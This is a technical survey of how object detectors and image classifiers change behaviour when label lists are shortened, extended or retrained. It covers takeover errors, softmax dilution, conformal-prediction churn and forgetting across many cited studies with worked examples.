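In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on eleven detectors, several of them from 2026. In their example, a user gives the detector Grounding DINO-L a photograph containing a vase and eight labels, including "bowl" but not "vase". The detector reports the vase as a bowl.

The experiment used 5,000 photographs from a collection with 80 categories. Eight categories were chosen for each photograph, regardless of what was in it. In the first run, the detector received all 80 names, and any reports outside the eight were discarded. In the second, it received only the eight names. Both runs were scored on the same eight categories, so the difference between the scores is how much leaving out the other 72 names lowers the score.

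The score is AP50, or average precision at 50% overlap. A report is correct if it has the right label and the area its box shares with the object's true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. For each category, the evaluator ranks the reports by confidence, works down the ranking and calculates the precision at each level of recall. AP50 is the average of these precisions, averaged again over the categories, on a scale from 0 to 100. A false report lowers the score most when it ranks above true ones.

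| Detector | Does the text affect how it processes the image? | AP50 points lost with eight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-L | Yes | 16.2 |
| LLMDet-L | Yes | 12.9 |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | Yes | 8.9 |
| GLIP-T | Yes | 3.9 |
| Grounding DINO-B | Yes | 3.0 |
| YOLO-World | Yes | 1.0 |
| WeDetect | No | 0.2 |
| YOLOE | No | −0.2 |
| OWLv2 | No | −0.4 |
| OV-DEIM-S | Yes | −0.7 |
| HDINO-T | Yes | −1.2 |

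Grounding DINO-L's score fell from 72.0 to 55.8. LLMDet-L scored highest of the eleven detectors with the full list but fourth with eight labels, so someone who chose a detector by its published full-list score could easily choose the wrong one for a short list.

The loss has two plausible explanations. With "vase" gone, "bowl" may score highest because no better-matching word remains. But most of these detectors also mix the words into the image features, so deleting a word can change the numbers that represent the vase itself.

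To separate these causes, the researchers kept the permitted answers at eight and gave the detector extra names only as context. Adding the names of other objects in the photograph recovered 12.4 of the 16.2 points Grounding DINO-L had lost, while adding the same number of names of absent objects recovered only 0.7. So most of the loss came from changed features, and the missing names that mattered were those of objects in the photograph.

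A more direct test used 587 objects in 400 photographs. The researchers removed each object's name at one stage inside the model without changing the final scoring step. This raised the object's chance of getting another label by 15.8 percentage points, compared with removing the name of something absent from the photograph.

In one study, a "takeover" is an error in which a detector reports an unlisted object as something on its list. With eight labels, Grounding DINO-L did this for 52 of every 100 unlisted objects. The researchers then had CLIP suggest eight names for each photograph from a bank of 1,203. The detector used these names as context but couldn't report them, and takeovers fell to about 10 per 100. For LLMDet-L, they fell from 58 to 24 per 100.

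A later step removed suggestions too close to a listed category, because extra names for trains could lower the score of a real train. With this filter, takeovers stayed at about the same level and the method recovered 79% of Grounding DINO-L's lost AP50. The method needs no training and adds about 40 milliseconds per image. But adding names to a list that was already complete lowered Grounding DINO-L's score by 2.3 points.

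The takeover rates are higher than many users would see in practice, because they include every report with a confidence above 0.05. The model labeled the vase a bowl with a confidence of 0.294. A strict threshold would have removed that report, but probably also some correct detections of bowls.

The loss also depends heavily on the choice of labels. It almost disappeared when the researchers took the labels from a caption of each photograph, so that most of the listed things were present. Tsourveloudis found that Grounding DINO did much better with short lists, probably because those lists contained only things in the picture. But when someone searches for a rare object, most images contain nothing on the list. When Zhang and colleagues asked for eight categories that were all absent, Grounding DINO-L made at least one false report in 99% of images. Suggested names reduced this to 42%.

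### Detectors that process the image separately

OWLv2, YOLOE and WeDetect lost almost nothing because they compute their image features without using the text, so the features representing the vase stay the same whatever the operator types. HDINO-T and OV-DEIM-S also showed no loss, although text does affect their processing. A detector's design is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will show a loss, and an operator would have to test the detector to find out.

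Even the separate designs don't ignore an object whose name has been removed. In a related test on OWLv2, removing an object's own name raised takeovers by 24.7 percentage points compared with removing the name of an absent object, although the image features were the same. The model used the next-best name instead. This test kept each image's top 20 reports with no minimum score, so many of the takeovers probably had low scores, and low-scoring false reports lower AP50 only slightly.

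*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical case of the same problem. A drone looking for a missing hiker in a forest might search for the person and for dropped clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags. The researchers further trained four detectors on forest pictures with all six labels. GLIP then scored 67.9 for "person" when all six labels were on the list, but only 50.2 when "person" was the only one. OWLv2 scored 59.0 either way. These scores are averages over overlap requirements of 50% and stricter.

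An operator who cared only about people and cut the list down to that one category would therefore have made GLIP much worse at finding them. The operator would be unlikely to guess this. The effect was specific to GLIP, since the same change shifted the scores of the other two text-mixing detectors, Grounding DINO and OmDet-Turbo, by less than one point.

### Models trained to report absence

Developers can also train a model to answer that nothing on the list is there. Meta's SAM 3, which Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe, takes a short phrase and outlines every matching object. It calculates each object's score in two parts:

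score = P(the phrase applies to something in the image) × P(this object matches, if so)

If the first probability is close to zero, every object's score is too, and the model returns nothing. SAM 3 was trained with hard negatives, phrases for absent things that the model is likely to mistake for something present. Carion and colleagues measured the result by the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. In shorter training runs, adding 30 hard negatives per image raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68. The finished model scored 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people.

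SAM 3 also processes each phrase separately, so its output for "bowl" can't change when an operator stops prompting it for "vase". It may still label a vase as a bowl, but it would have done so before the edit as well.

The presence check can also fail in the other direction, by rejecting things that are there. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) tested it on many kinds of phrase. For ordinary object names, SAM 3 typically accepted that the object was present in 99% of images. But on COD10K, a set of images for testing camouflaged object detection, it accepted the phrase "camouflaged object" in only 2%. When the researchers forced the presence probability to 1, the overlap between the model's outlines and the true ones rose from 0.010 to 0.469, so the model could find many of the objects but the presence check was suppressing them. An operator who asked for "hidden explosives" might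 therefore get an empty report and conclude that the area was clear. Switching the check off doesn't solve the problem, because the model can then no longer answer "none".

A robot that searches its memory for an object must be able to recognize that the object isn't there. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) measured how often such a system found nothing when the object was absent. A language model that relied on stored captions did so for 9% of the requests. Running SAM 3 over every stored image raised this to 68%, and running it only on the most promising images raised it to 78%. Checking fewer images helped because each image is another chance for a false match. A detector that is wrong on 1% of frames would make at least one false report in about 63% of 100-frame flights, if its errors were independent.

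Absence is harder to recognise when the rest of the picture suggests that the thing should be there. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested OWLv2, YOLOE-26 and Grounding DINO on 452 pairs of images, each an original and a copy edited to remove an essential part of an object. The detectors had to find that part, and their scores ranked an original above an edited image at most 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So a detector can be barely affected by changes in the label list and still be poor at detecting that something is missing.

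*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) adds a component that flags words in a question when they name something the image doesn't contain. The researchers trained it only on clear cases so that it wouldn't flag things that are partly visible or arguable. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but the training data leaves out the borderline objects that a badly worded category is most likely to catch.

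### Deleting a category

In many systems, then, when an operator deletes a category, its members are sorted into the remaining ones. Suppose a website sorts posts into "news", "satire" and "false claim", and the operator deletes "satire" because nobody reads those reports. Satirical posts keep arriving, and a classifier that has to choose a label will label them as news or false claims. If the site automatically removes false claims, it will now remove the satire labeled that way. The supervisor's chart shows a rise in false claims, which looks like a wave of misinformation even though a settings change caused it. The detector experiments don't show how often this would happen with text, and a language model with a written policy could avoid it if the policy allowed the answer "none of these".

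What happens to things that fit no category depends on the system. The drone-payload software would stop reporting them, Claude Code's auto mode would become stricter about them, and the Uber car in Tempe treated them as stationary. Somebody therefore has to deliberately choose a separate consequence for a "none of these" label.

An operator who only wants to stop receiving reports about a category can often leave its name on the list and discard those reports. Zhang and colleagues' full-list run did this and scored 72.0, compared with 55.8 for the shortened list. In the earlier example, the system would still label the rock as a rock, then drop it from the report. But if nobody ever deletes names, the list keeps getting longer, and each new name can change the scores of existing ones.

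## What happens to existing categories when a label is added without retraining?

When an operator adds a category by typing its name, the new label can lower the scores of the old ones, so the system can stop reporting something it used to report. The operator would probably expect the system to start reporting one more thing and otherwise behave as before.

Suppose an online shop photographs returned parcels and sends a photograph to a human reviewer whenever the probability of "damaged packaging" is at least 0.5. For one photograph, the model's raw scores are 2 for "damaged packaging" and 1 for "intact box". Softmax turns each score into a share of a total for the whole list:

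P(damaged packaging) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73

The parcel goes to a reviewer. Then the operator adds "torn label", which also scores 2 on this photograph:

P(damaged packaging) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e²) = 7.39 / 17.50 = 0.42

| Label | Raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged packaging | 2 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Intact box | 1 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Torn label | 2 | not listed | 0.42 |

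The photograph, the model and the raw score for "damaged packaging" are the same as before, but now nobody reviews the parcel. In general, if the new label gets probability q, every old probability shrinks by the same factor:

new probability = old probability × (1 − q)

With softmax, then, a new label always lowers the old probabilities, even if it doesn't match the photograph very well. A raw score of 1.6 for "torn label" would have pushed "damaged packaging" below 0.5, though it would still have been the most likely label. Twenty unrelated labels with a raw score of −1 each would have lowered the probability of "damaged packaging" to 0.42. An operator who imports a long list of product types could therefore stop some reviews without adding any labels related to damage.

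A system that reports only its most likely label is safer in one respect, because adding a label shrinks the old labels' probabilities by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. An old label loses first place only if a new one scores higher. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* that this can still happen often. When they gave CLIP photographs of insects and the names of five kinds of insect, it chose the right name 81.2% of the time. When they added the names of 95 other things, accuracy on the same photographs fell to 57.0%. Accuracy on flowers fell by only about half a percentage point on average, so the damage depends on which labels compete. The researchers also found that adding three names chosen to cause errors could severely reduce accuracy. Newer models would probably do better, and anyone with labelled test photographs would at least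 notice a drop this large.

### Prediction sets and coverage

Some systems return several plausible labels instead of one, and this makes changes harder to notice. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing such a set so that it has a guaranteed chance of containing the true label. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the basic version, which works like this for a 90% guarantee:

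1. The operator collects some labelled photographs that the model did not train on, say 500. These are the calibration examples.
2. For each one, the software calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high number means that the model was badly wrong.
3. The software sorts the 500 numbers and takes the 451st smallest as the cutoff, because 501 × 0.9 rounds up to 451.
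4. For a new photograph, the set includes every label whose number is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.6, that means every label with a probability of at least 0.4.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces larger sets. But the new photographs have to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which roughly means they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. The 90% is also an average, so the rate can be much lower for some categories.

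Coverage is the share of photographs whose set contains the true label. Removing the eleven wrong labels from a set of twelve doesn't change coverage.

The cutoff depends on the scores during calibration, so adding labels afterwards can break the guarantee. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated three image models on 250 categories and then added 750 names that fitted none of the test photographs. Coverage fell from 90% to between 78% and 80%. With another scoring rule, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one, coverage fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. Recalibrating with the longer list restored the guarantee. Someone monitoring coverage with labelled photographs in this experiment would have noticed the problem and known how to fix it.

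### Churn that coverage doesn't show

Coverage can also stay almost the same while many decisions change. In *Coverage Hides Churn*, Sharma and Tapadiya (2026) measured churn, which is how much decisions about existing categories change after an update that was not meant to affect them. They used photographs of dishes, cars and birds, and sketches and artistic renditions of objects. They tested eleven settings using two image models, CLIP and SigLIP, and several calibration sizes. In each setting, they randomly split the categories in half, calibrated one half, added the other, and compared every decision about the original labels before and after the addition. They repeated this with five different splits.

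Their main scoring rule compares each label with an average over the list instead of a total:

score(c) = similarity(c) − T log[(1/K) Σ exp(similarity(j) / T)]

K is the number of labels, j runs over all of them, and T is the temperature, a fixed setting that controls how strongly the best matches dominate. The part after the minus sign is the normaliser, which is the same for every label on a given image. Dividing by K keeps the scores from falling merely because the list is longer, but they still depend on which labels the operator adds.

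After adding the new labels, the researchers updated the old ones in two ways. The frozen version rescored them with the longer list but kept the old calibration, so the guarantee no longer applied. The recalibrated version also rescored the old calibration examples and worked out new cutoffs, which kept the guarantee. These are the results for new images, across all eleven settings:

| | Frozen | Recalibrated |
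|---|---|---|
| Images with at least one changed decision about an old label | 48–78% | 53–90% |
| Revocation rate: old labels in the set that dropped out | 8.4–51.8% | 11.6–52.7% |
| Addition rate: old labels outside the set that came in | 0.1–0.9% | 0.2–2.5% |

Recalibration, the usual remedy, changed more decisions because it moved the cutoffs as well as the scores. It also made new random draws for borderline cases, which accounts for some of the changes. But recalibration still affected 68% to 79% of images when three of the settings were repeated with the original draws.

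The researchers kept the old calibration in five settings to isolate the normaliser's effect. At least one old decision changed on 60% to 67% of images. But coverage of the old categories moved by at most one percentage point, so a supervisor who watched only coverage would have had no reason to investigate.

These percentages may overstate the effect, because an image counts as affected if even one decision changes, and each image had between 50 and 465 old labels. If each of 50 decisions had an independent 2% chance of changing, about 64% of images would be affected. Many of the changes were probably improvements. When a photograph shows one of the new categories, every old label is wrong for it, so dropping one improves the set. Coverage also hardly changed, so most of the dropped labels were probably wrong.

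How much this matters depends on what the labels trigger. If a person picks from the set, losing wrong labels saves them time. But a shop might review every parcel whose set includes "damaged packaging", even when another label is more likely, to catch doubtful cases. Adding product types would then reduce the number of parcels it reviews, without anyone having decided to review fewer. Correct labels can drop out too. In one example, recalibrating after adding 51 dishes removed both old labels from a photograph's set, including the correct one.

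Old labels mostly drop out because the normaliser can rise much further than it can fall. If the list doubles in length and none of the new labels resembles the image, the average inside the logarithm roughly halves, which raises the old scores by at most T log 2. But if even one of them closely matches it, the average can become many times larger, and every old score falls. When the formula uses a total instead of an average, old scores can only fall.

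### PrefixCP

Sharma and Tapadiya propose a fix called PrefixCP, which scores each category against the list that existed when the operator added it. Suppose a list starts with "cat" and "dog", and the operator later adds "fox" and then "wolf". PrefixCP always scores "cat" and "dog" against the two-label list, "fox" against three labels and "wolf" against four, so adding "wolf" can't affect the other scores.

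The scores no longer add up to one set of probabilities, but PrefixCP doesn't require this because it calibrates each category separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the general method of dividing the calibration examples by category and comparing a new image only with examples of the category in question. If a category has 20 calibration examples, a new member's score is equally likely to take any of 21 ranks among them. PrefixCP includes the label if the score is in the top 18 ranks, and nine times out of ten if it is in the 19th. This gives (18 + 0.9) / 21 = 90% coverage for that category, averaged over possible calibration examples.

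PrefixCP also guarantees that an update won't change an old label's decision on any image, even one the system first sees after the update. A log of past decisions couldn't guarantee this. No old decision changed in any of the 55 runs.

However, the label sets are larger when decisions stay stable. The table compares the average number of labels per image under PrefixCP, full recalibration, and a method that scores every category, new or old, against the first list.

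| Images and model | First list for everything | PrefixCP | Full recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes, SigLIP | 13.7 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| Cars, CLIP | 30.1 | 29.6 | 28.8 |
| Renditions, SigLIP | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Sketches, SigLIP | 14.1 | 11.7 | 8.9 |

PrefixCP closed between 41% and 59% of the gap between the other two methods. For the sketches, a person checking every suggested label would have had about 31% more labels to check than with recalibration.

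PrefixCP also needs labelled examples of every new category, and most of the tests used 20. This removes much of the convenience of adding a category by typing its name. Someone who describes a new target to Draper's software just before a flight may have no labelled pictures.

The order of past updates also matters. In three settings, the researchers reached the same final list by adding the labels all at once, one at a time or in batches. The choice of method changed the set for between 50% and 66% of images, but moved average coverage by at most 0.15 percentage points. Two offices with identical label lists could therefore get different results because one added its labels more gradually.

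PrefixCP protects old decisions only when the operator adds labels. The operator has to keep the same model, descriptions and calibration scores, and has to calibrate again after deleting a label or rewording a description. PrefixCP also preserves mistakes, so if the "damaged packaging" label misses crushed corners when the operator adds it, it will keep missing them.

The results show that the problem can be widespread, but not how common it is in current products. The researchers heavily blurred the photographs of dishes, cars and birds to make them harder to classify, which probably made the sets larger and left more labels to lose. They did not blur the sketches and renditions, though, and recalibration still changed an old decision on at least 53% of images in those settings. Both image models, CLIP (2021) and SigLIP (2023), are small and fairly old. SigLIP normally scores each label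 separately, and the researchers added the shared normaliser for these tests.

### When new labels change more than the total

In some models, a new label can affect an old one in other ways. Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, studied models that label every pixel of an image. Using a list of 150 labels, they set thresholds so that the prediction sets would miss the true label on an average of 10% of pixels. They then extended the list to 845 labels and kept the same thresholds. CAT-Seg and FC-CLIP models missed the true label on between 13.8% and 15.4% of pixels, and exceeded the 10% target in all 500 random splits of the data.

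This was hardly visible in the sets themselves. One version of CAT-Seg went from an average of 1.91 to 2.16 labels per pixel, which would look like normal growth for a longer list, but it needed 3.47 to meet the target. SED, a third kind of model, became too cautious instead. It missed only 7.1% of pixels, but returned an average of 8.80 labels per pixel when 5.28 would have been enough. In both cases, an operator would have needed labelled images to notice the problem.

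CAT-Seg's problem came largely from a shortcut that keeps only the 256 labels with the best initial scores in each part of an image, so new labels can displace an old one. When Munim and colleagues removed this limit from a smaller version, its misses fell from 15.9% to 7.7%. SED has no such limit in its normal mode, but its labels affect one another's scores inside the network, so adding a label can raise or lower an old one's score.

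Calibrating once with the longest list an operator might use may not be safe. When the researchers calibrated SED with all 845 names and then gave each image its own shorter list, SED missed 18.8% of pixels with the worst list they tried for each image.

One fix is to score every label against a fixed bank of several hundred names, whatever is on the operator's list. With this change, the models met the 10% target for the original labels at every list length tested, without retraining. CAT-Seg and SED needed at most one more label per pixel than they did with recalibration, and FC-CLIP needed about three more in one test. One version of CAT-Seg took 3.7 times as long to process an image. The guarantee for the original labels doesn't extend to new ones. With the same threshold, that version of CAT-Seg missed about 34% of the pixels of an average added label, partly because the added labels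 were rarer and harder.

Munim and colleagues also tested three versions of Grounding DINO, the family of detectors that reported an unlisted vase as a bowl. They calibrated each version with 80 names so that its sets would lack the correct label for 10% of objects. Adding 20 names to the prompt raised the share to 18.3% for one version, while the other two stayed within the target. When the researchers used 1,204 names and split them into groups of 40, all three versions met the target because the original names stayed together in their own groups. The effect of adding a label can therefore depend on how the software divides a long list, and an operator may never see that division.

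### Scoring each label separately

A model can avoid a shared total by scoring each label separately. A common way to do this is the sigmoid function:

P(label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Some detectors compute each label's probability separately, so adding a label doesn't change the probabilities of the others. With a raw score of 2, "damaged packaging" gets 0.88 whether or not "torn label" is on the list. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, so a parcel can have a high probability of both. In tests by Munim and colleagues, OWLv2, a detector of this kind, still met the 10% target with 1,204 names while using the threshold from the 80-name list.

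Robots that learn about new hazards as they explore particularly need to add labels without affecting existing ones. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts with an empty list of hazards and adds to it when a larger model or a person identifies one. The robot measures the distance between the numbers representing an object and those representing each label, so a new label doesn't change the distances to the old ones. As the list grew from one label to four, coverage stayed near 90%, while coverage for a softmax method with a fixed threshold fell from 100% to zero. This is an extreme case, because softmax gives the only label on a list a probability of 1 whatever the camera sees.

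Scoring each label separately helps only if the rest of the software also treats the labels separately. If the software reports only the highest-scoring label, a new label can still replace an old one. When Munim and colleagues passed scores that didn't depend on the list of labels through softmax before applying a threshold, misses rose above the target again, to between 12.2% and 17.4%.

Separate scoring can also make a system less precise. Some images match almost every label fairly well, and a shared normaliser corrects for this. In Sharma and Tapadiya's tests on dishes, plain similarity scores kept every old decision stable but returned 17.7 labels per image, compared with 12.2 for PrefixCP. CLIPSeg, a model that labels pixels, scores each label separately by design and needed 46.2 labels per pixel to meet the 10% target with 845 names. OWLv2 did much better, so the loss of precision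 depends on the model.

A new label can also change what a system does about a familiar object, even if the old labels' scores stay the same. The robot described by Wang and colleagues keeps the largest safety distance required by any label in an object's set. If a new hazard is added to a chair's set, the robot will give that chair more room. This design is cautious, but too much caution can stop a robot from doing its job. In simulated homes, the robot reached all its targets in 12.7% of runs when five kinds of object had safety distances. This fell to 9.1% when all 21 kinds had the largest distance, because the extra space around objects blocked narrow passages.

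Separate scoring also does not help with hazards missing from the list. If no label is close enough to an object, the robot treats it as an ordinary obstacle and adds no extra distance. If a wrong label is close enough, the robot uses that label's distance. The coverage guarantee applies only if the true label is on the list and the model or person supplying the labels is right.

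## What happens to existing categories when new ones are trained in?

If a model's categories are in its trained output layer, adding one means training the model again, which can make it worse at its existing categories. Researchers call this forgetting. A team that kept all its old training examples can mostly avoid it by training on the old and new examples together. But full retraining can be too expensive, and the old examples may be private or no longer available. Class-incremental learning means training a model on new categories in stages, with little or no access to the old data.

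### Why training on new categories damages old ones

During training, the program compares the model's answer for each example with the right one, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. With softmax and the usual measure of error, each category's row of weights in the last layer, w_k, changes like this:

new w_k = w_k − λ (p_k − y_k) h

Here h is the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce for the image, p_k is the model's probability for category k, and λ is the step size. y_k is 1 for the right category and 0 for all others. So every example of a new category moves the old categories' rows away from that example's h. If the training set contains only new categories, nothing moves those rows back.

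Suppose the online shop that photographs returned parcels trains in "torn label" instead of typing it. To keep the arithmetic short, h has only two numbers, one for dents and one for rips, and the model's other labels are left out. The first training photograph of a torn label has h = (1, 1), and the model gives "damaged packaging" a probability of 0.95. This is the effect of one step with λ = 1:

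| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "damaged packaging" | (2, 1) | (1.05, 0.05) |
| Row for "torn label" | (0, 0) | (0.95, 0.95) |
| Score for "damaged packaging" on an old photograph, h = (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Score for "torn label" on the same photograph | 0 | 1.43 |

The model now labels the old photograph "torn label", although nobody trained it on anything about damaged packaging. Real training steps are much smaller, but there are thousands of them. Training also changes the earlier layers, which all the categories share, so the h of an old photograph can change too.

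The usual remedy is replay. The team stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones, so the training program minimises a combined error:

error = α × (average error on stored old examples) + (1 − α) × (average error on new examples)

α is usually one half. The old examples keep moving the old rows back towards the images they should match. According to *LibContinual* (2025), how well this works depends on the size and quality of the stored sample, but storing more examples takes more memory and can create privacy risks.

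In *AccentCL*, Tseng, Quamer and colleagues (2026) used replay to add accents to a model that classifies English speakers by accent. The model began with five groups of accents, such as South Asian and Australasian. For replay, they stored up to 2,000 recordings per group, about 10% of the training data, then added Spanish-accented English and later Chinese-accented English. They also kept a frozen copy of the old model and penalised the new model if its probabilities for the old accents moved away from the copy's.

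This penalty compares only the old labels. A model could therefore preserve their probabilities relative to each other and still score "Spanish" above all of them. The researchers added another penalty for this:

penalty = max(0, score of new label − score of true old label + 0.3)

The margin loss is zero only when the true label leads by at least 0.3. Accuracy on the original accents, averaged so that each accent counts equally, was 77.1% before the first addition and 77.3% afterwards. After the second addition, accuracy on the earlier accents was 77.6%. The model learned the new accents less evenly, with an F1 of 83.3% for Spanish and 61.8% for Chinese. The results for the old accents are good, but they come from a single training run, and an average can't show whether one accent got much worse while the others improved.

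### When one category collapses

Researchers commonly measure forgetting separately for each category:

forgetting = (accuracy when first learned − accuracy now) / accuracy when first learned

A score of 0 means the model has forgotten nothing, 1 means it now gets every member of the category wrong, and a negative score means its accuracy has improved.

For example, a parcel company might use a model with 20 categories, including "lithium battery" because batteries can catch fire. The model classifies 90% of the items in each category correctly. Then the developer trains in new product types, and accuracy falls to 27% for batteries and 89% in each of the other 19 original categories.

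| Accuracy on the old categories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 20 categories | 90% | 85.9% |
| Share of items labelled correctly, if 1% are batteries | 90% | 88.4% |
| Lithium batteries | 90% | 27% |

Forgetting is 0.70 for batteries and about 0.01 for everything else. A supervisor who watches the share of items labelled correctly would see it drop by 1.6 percentage points, and might well accept that in exchange for the new product types.

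Training in new categories can make a model forget some old categories much more than others. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, studied 1,200 updates to image classifiers, using two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 categories). Although they replayed the same number of stored examples for every old category, the gap in forgetting between the most and least forgotten categories averaged between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the collection and the stage of training. The average gap between the more forgotten half of the categories and the less forgotten half was 0.25 to 0.28. In 12% of updates, the model forgot one category heavily while getting slightly better at another.

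Storing more examples helped, but large gaps remained. These are the averages after the second round of additions:

| Share of old examples stored | CIFAR-100: most vs least forgotten | CIFAR-100: gap between halves | Tiny-ImageNet: most vs least forgotten | Tiny-ImageNet: gap between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

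Chance probably explains some of this, because each category had only 100 or 50 test images and picking the two most extreme categories exaggerates noise. The networks were also small, and the researchers deliberately used plain replay without extra penalties like those in AccentCL. But chance can't explain all of it, because measurements taken during training predicted fairly well which categories the model would forget.

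Tamajo and colleagues measured three kinds of interference in the last layer. The first comes from a category's own stored examples, which can be unrepresentative. If most of the stored batteries are laptop batteries, for instance, replaying them will move the weights in a different direction than training on the full set of battery photographs would. The second comes from the stored examples of other old categories, which can be unrepresentative in the same way and change the weights so that the model recognizes batteries less well. The third comes from the new categories' examples, which move the battery row directly, as in the torn-label example.

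The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of interference and forgetting. A correlation of 1 would mean that the categories rank in the same order by interference as by forgetting, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Source of interference | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The category's own stored examples | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Examples of new categories | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
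| Stored examples of other old categories | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| All three together | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

The researchers also repeated some updates, changing the new categories but keeping the same stored examples, starting weights and random seed. When the new categories interfered more with an old one, that category's stored examples tended to be a worse substitute for its full training set. So a sample of battery photographs that worked well for one update may not be good enough for the next.

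For most teams, testing every old category after an update is probably more practical than predicting which ones will be forgotten. A developer could try to predict this from how similar each old category is to the new ones, but Tamajo and colleagues found that an earlier measure of this similarity had an average correlation with forgetting of only 0.25 in the later Tiny-ImageNet updates. Their own measurements predict forgetting better, and those from the first quarter of training work nearly as well as those from all of it. However, computing them requires the full original training data, and a team that still has that data could often just retrain on it.

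### Splitting a category

In these experiments, the old categories kept their meaning. But operators often want finer categories, such as "school bus" within "bus". They then have to relabel the old examples or collect and label new ones.

*Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) compared the two options. In its largest classification test, a model first learned to sort photographs of living things into 123 orders, which are broad biological groups, and then had to sort them into 810 species. The researchers had 50,000 old photographs labelled by order and the budget to label 50,000 by species.

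| Training data for the species model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old photographs, relabelled by species | 71.3% |
| New photographs, labelled by species | 73.6% |
| New photographs, plus old ones with their old labels | 83.0% |
| The same, also using the list of which species belong to which order | 84.3% |
| All 100,000 photographs labelled by species | 84.5% |

Labelling new photographs was only slightly better by itself. Most of the benefit came from keeping the old photographs as well, because a coarse label still carries information. If an old photograph is labelled "dog", the model's probabilities for all the dog breeds should add up to nearly 1, and training can penalise the model when they don't. Training this way came within 0.2 percentage points of labelling everything by species, at half the labelling cost.

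The researchers' conclusion that one should always label new data seems too strong as general advice. They assumed that labelling a new photograph costs the same as relabelling an old one, but relabelling may cost less if someone only has to choose a breed for pictures already marked "dog". Their best method also relies on the old labels still being true. A beagle is still a dog after the split, but if an operator changes what counts as a dog, some of the old labels become wrong. On a street-scene dataset whose new version merged some categories and split others, adding up the probabilities worked no better than training on both sets of labels.

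Lin and colleagues kept all their old data, so they avoided most forgetting. In *CLEO*, Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024) studied splitting categories without the old data, using models that label every pixel of an image. In one test on street scenes, the model learned seven broad categories such as "vehicle". They then split six of these over six updates, leaving one original member in each parent category. They scored three groups separately: categories that never split, new categories split off from a parent, and whatever remained in the parent. The score is the area where the model's label and the true label overlap, divided by the total area the two labels cover, on a scale from 0 to 100.

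| Training method | Never split | Split off | Left in the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only on the new labels | 0.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| MiB | 90.2 | 18.3 | 11.4 |
| PLOP | 86.0 | 31.9 | 15.5 |
| RCIL | 89.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| MoOn, the researchers' own method | 90.2 | 42.3 | 35.8 |
| All final categories at once, with all the data | 90.3 | 61.2 | 48.0 |

MiB, PLOP and RCIL, which are established methods for preventing forgetting, did well on "sky", but this is weak evidence because "sky" was the only category that never split. They did much worse on what was left in the parent categories after the new ones were split off. An operator who splits "bicycle" off from "vehicle" might therefore get a model that is bad at recognising the remaining vehicles, even though "vehicle" is still one of its categories.

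Part of the reason is that such methods often train the new model to imitate the old one. If the old model labels a bicycle "vehicle" and the new model correctly labels it "bicycle", training penalises the right answer. MoOn adds the new model's probabilities for "vehicle" and "bicycle" before comparing the sum with the old model's probability for "vehicle". If the new probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8 and the old one is 0.9, there is no penalty.

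Even MoOn failed when there were many updates. On another collection of street scenes, it scored 21.4 overall when the researchers made all the splits at once, but only 6.5 when they split one parent category at a time over ten updates. A model trained on everything together scored 25.5. A team planning several splits should probably make them in one update, though one large change may be harder to review than several small ones.

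Muralidhara and colleagues left merging categories to future work. They suggest that ordinary software could combine the model's predictions for two categories after it makes them, which requires no training and so causes no forgetting.

Real categories don't always develop from broad to narrow. In *Online Continual Learning with Dynamic Label Hierarchies*, Wang, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on labels that arrived in any order, such as "Siamese cat", then "plant", then "feline". They found that models learn and forget broad and narrow categories at different rates, which makes the standard remedies for forgetting unreliable. Freezing the part of the network that turns images into numbers protected the narrow categories but hurt the broad ones. Training the model to imitate its older version sometimes failed because the older version was worse at a particular level of the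 category tree. Their method did better by arranging the model's internal features to match the tree.

Another approach is to forbid some changes. In *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Anchoring for CLIP-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), a language model places new categories in a tree and is instructed never to delete a category or move one to a different parent. This keeps the existing tree stable but prevents anyone from correcting a category that was misplaced from the start.

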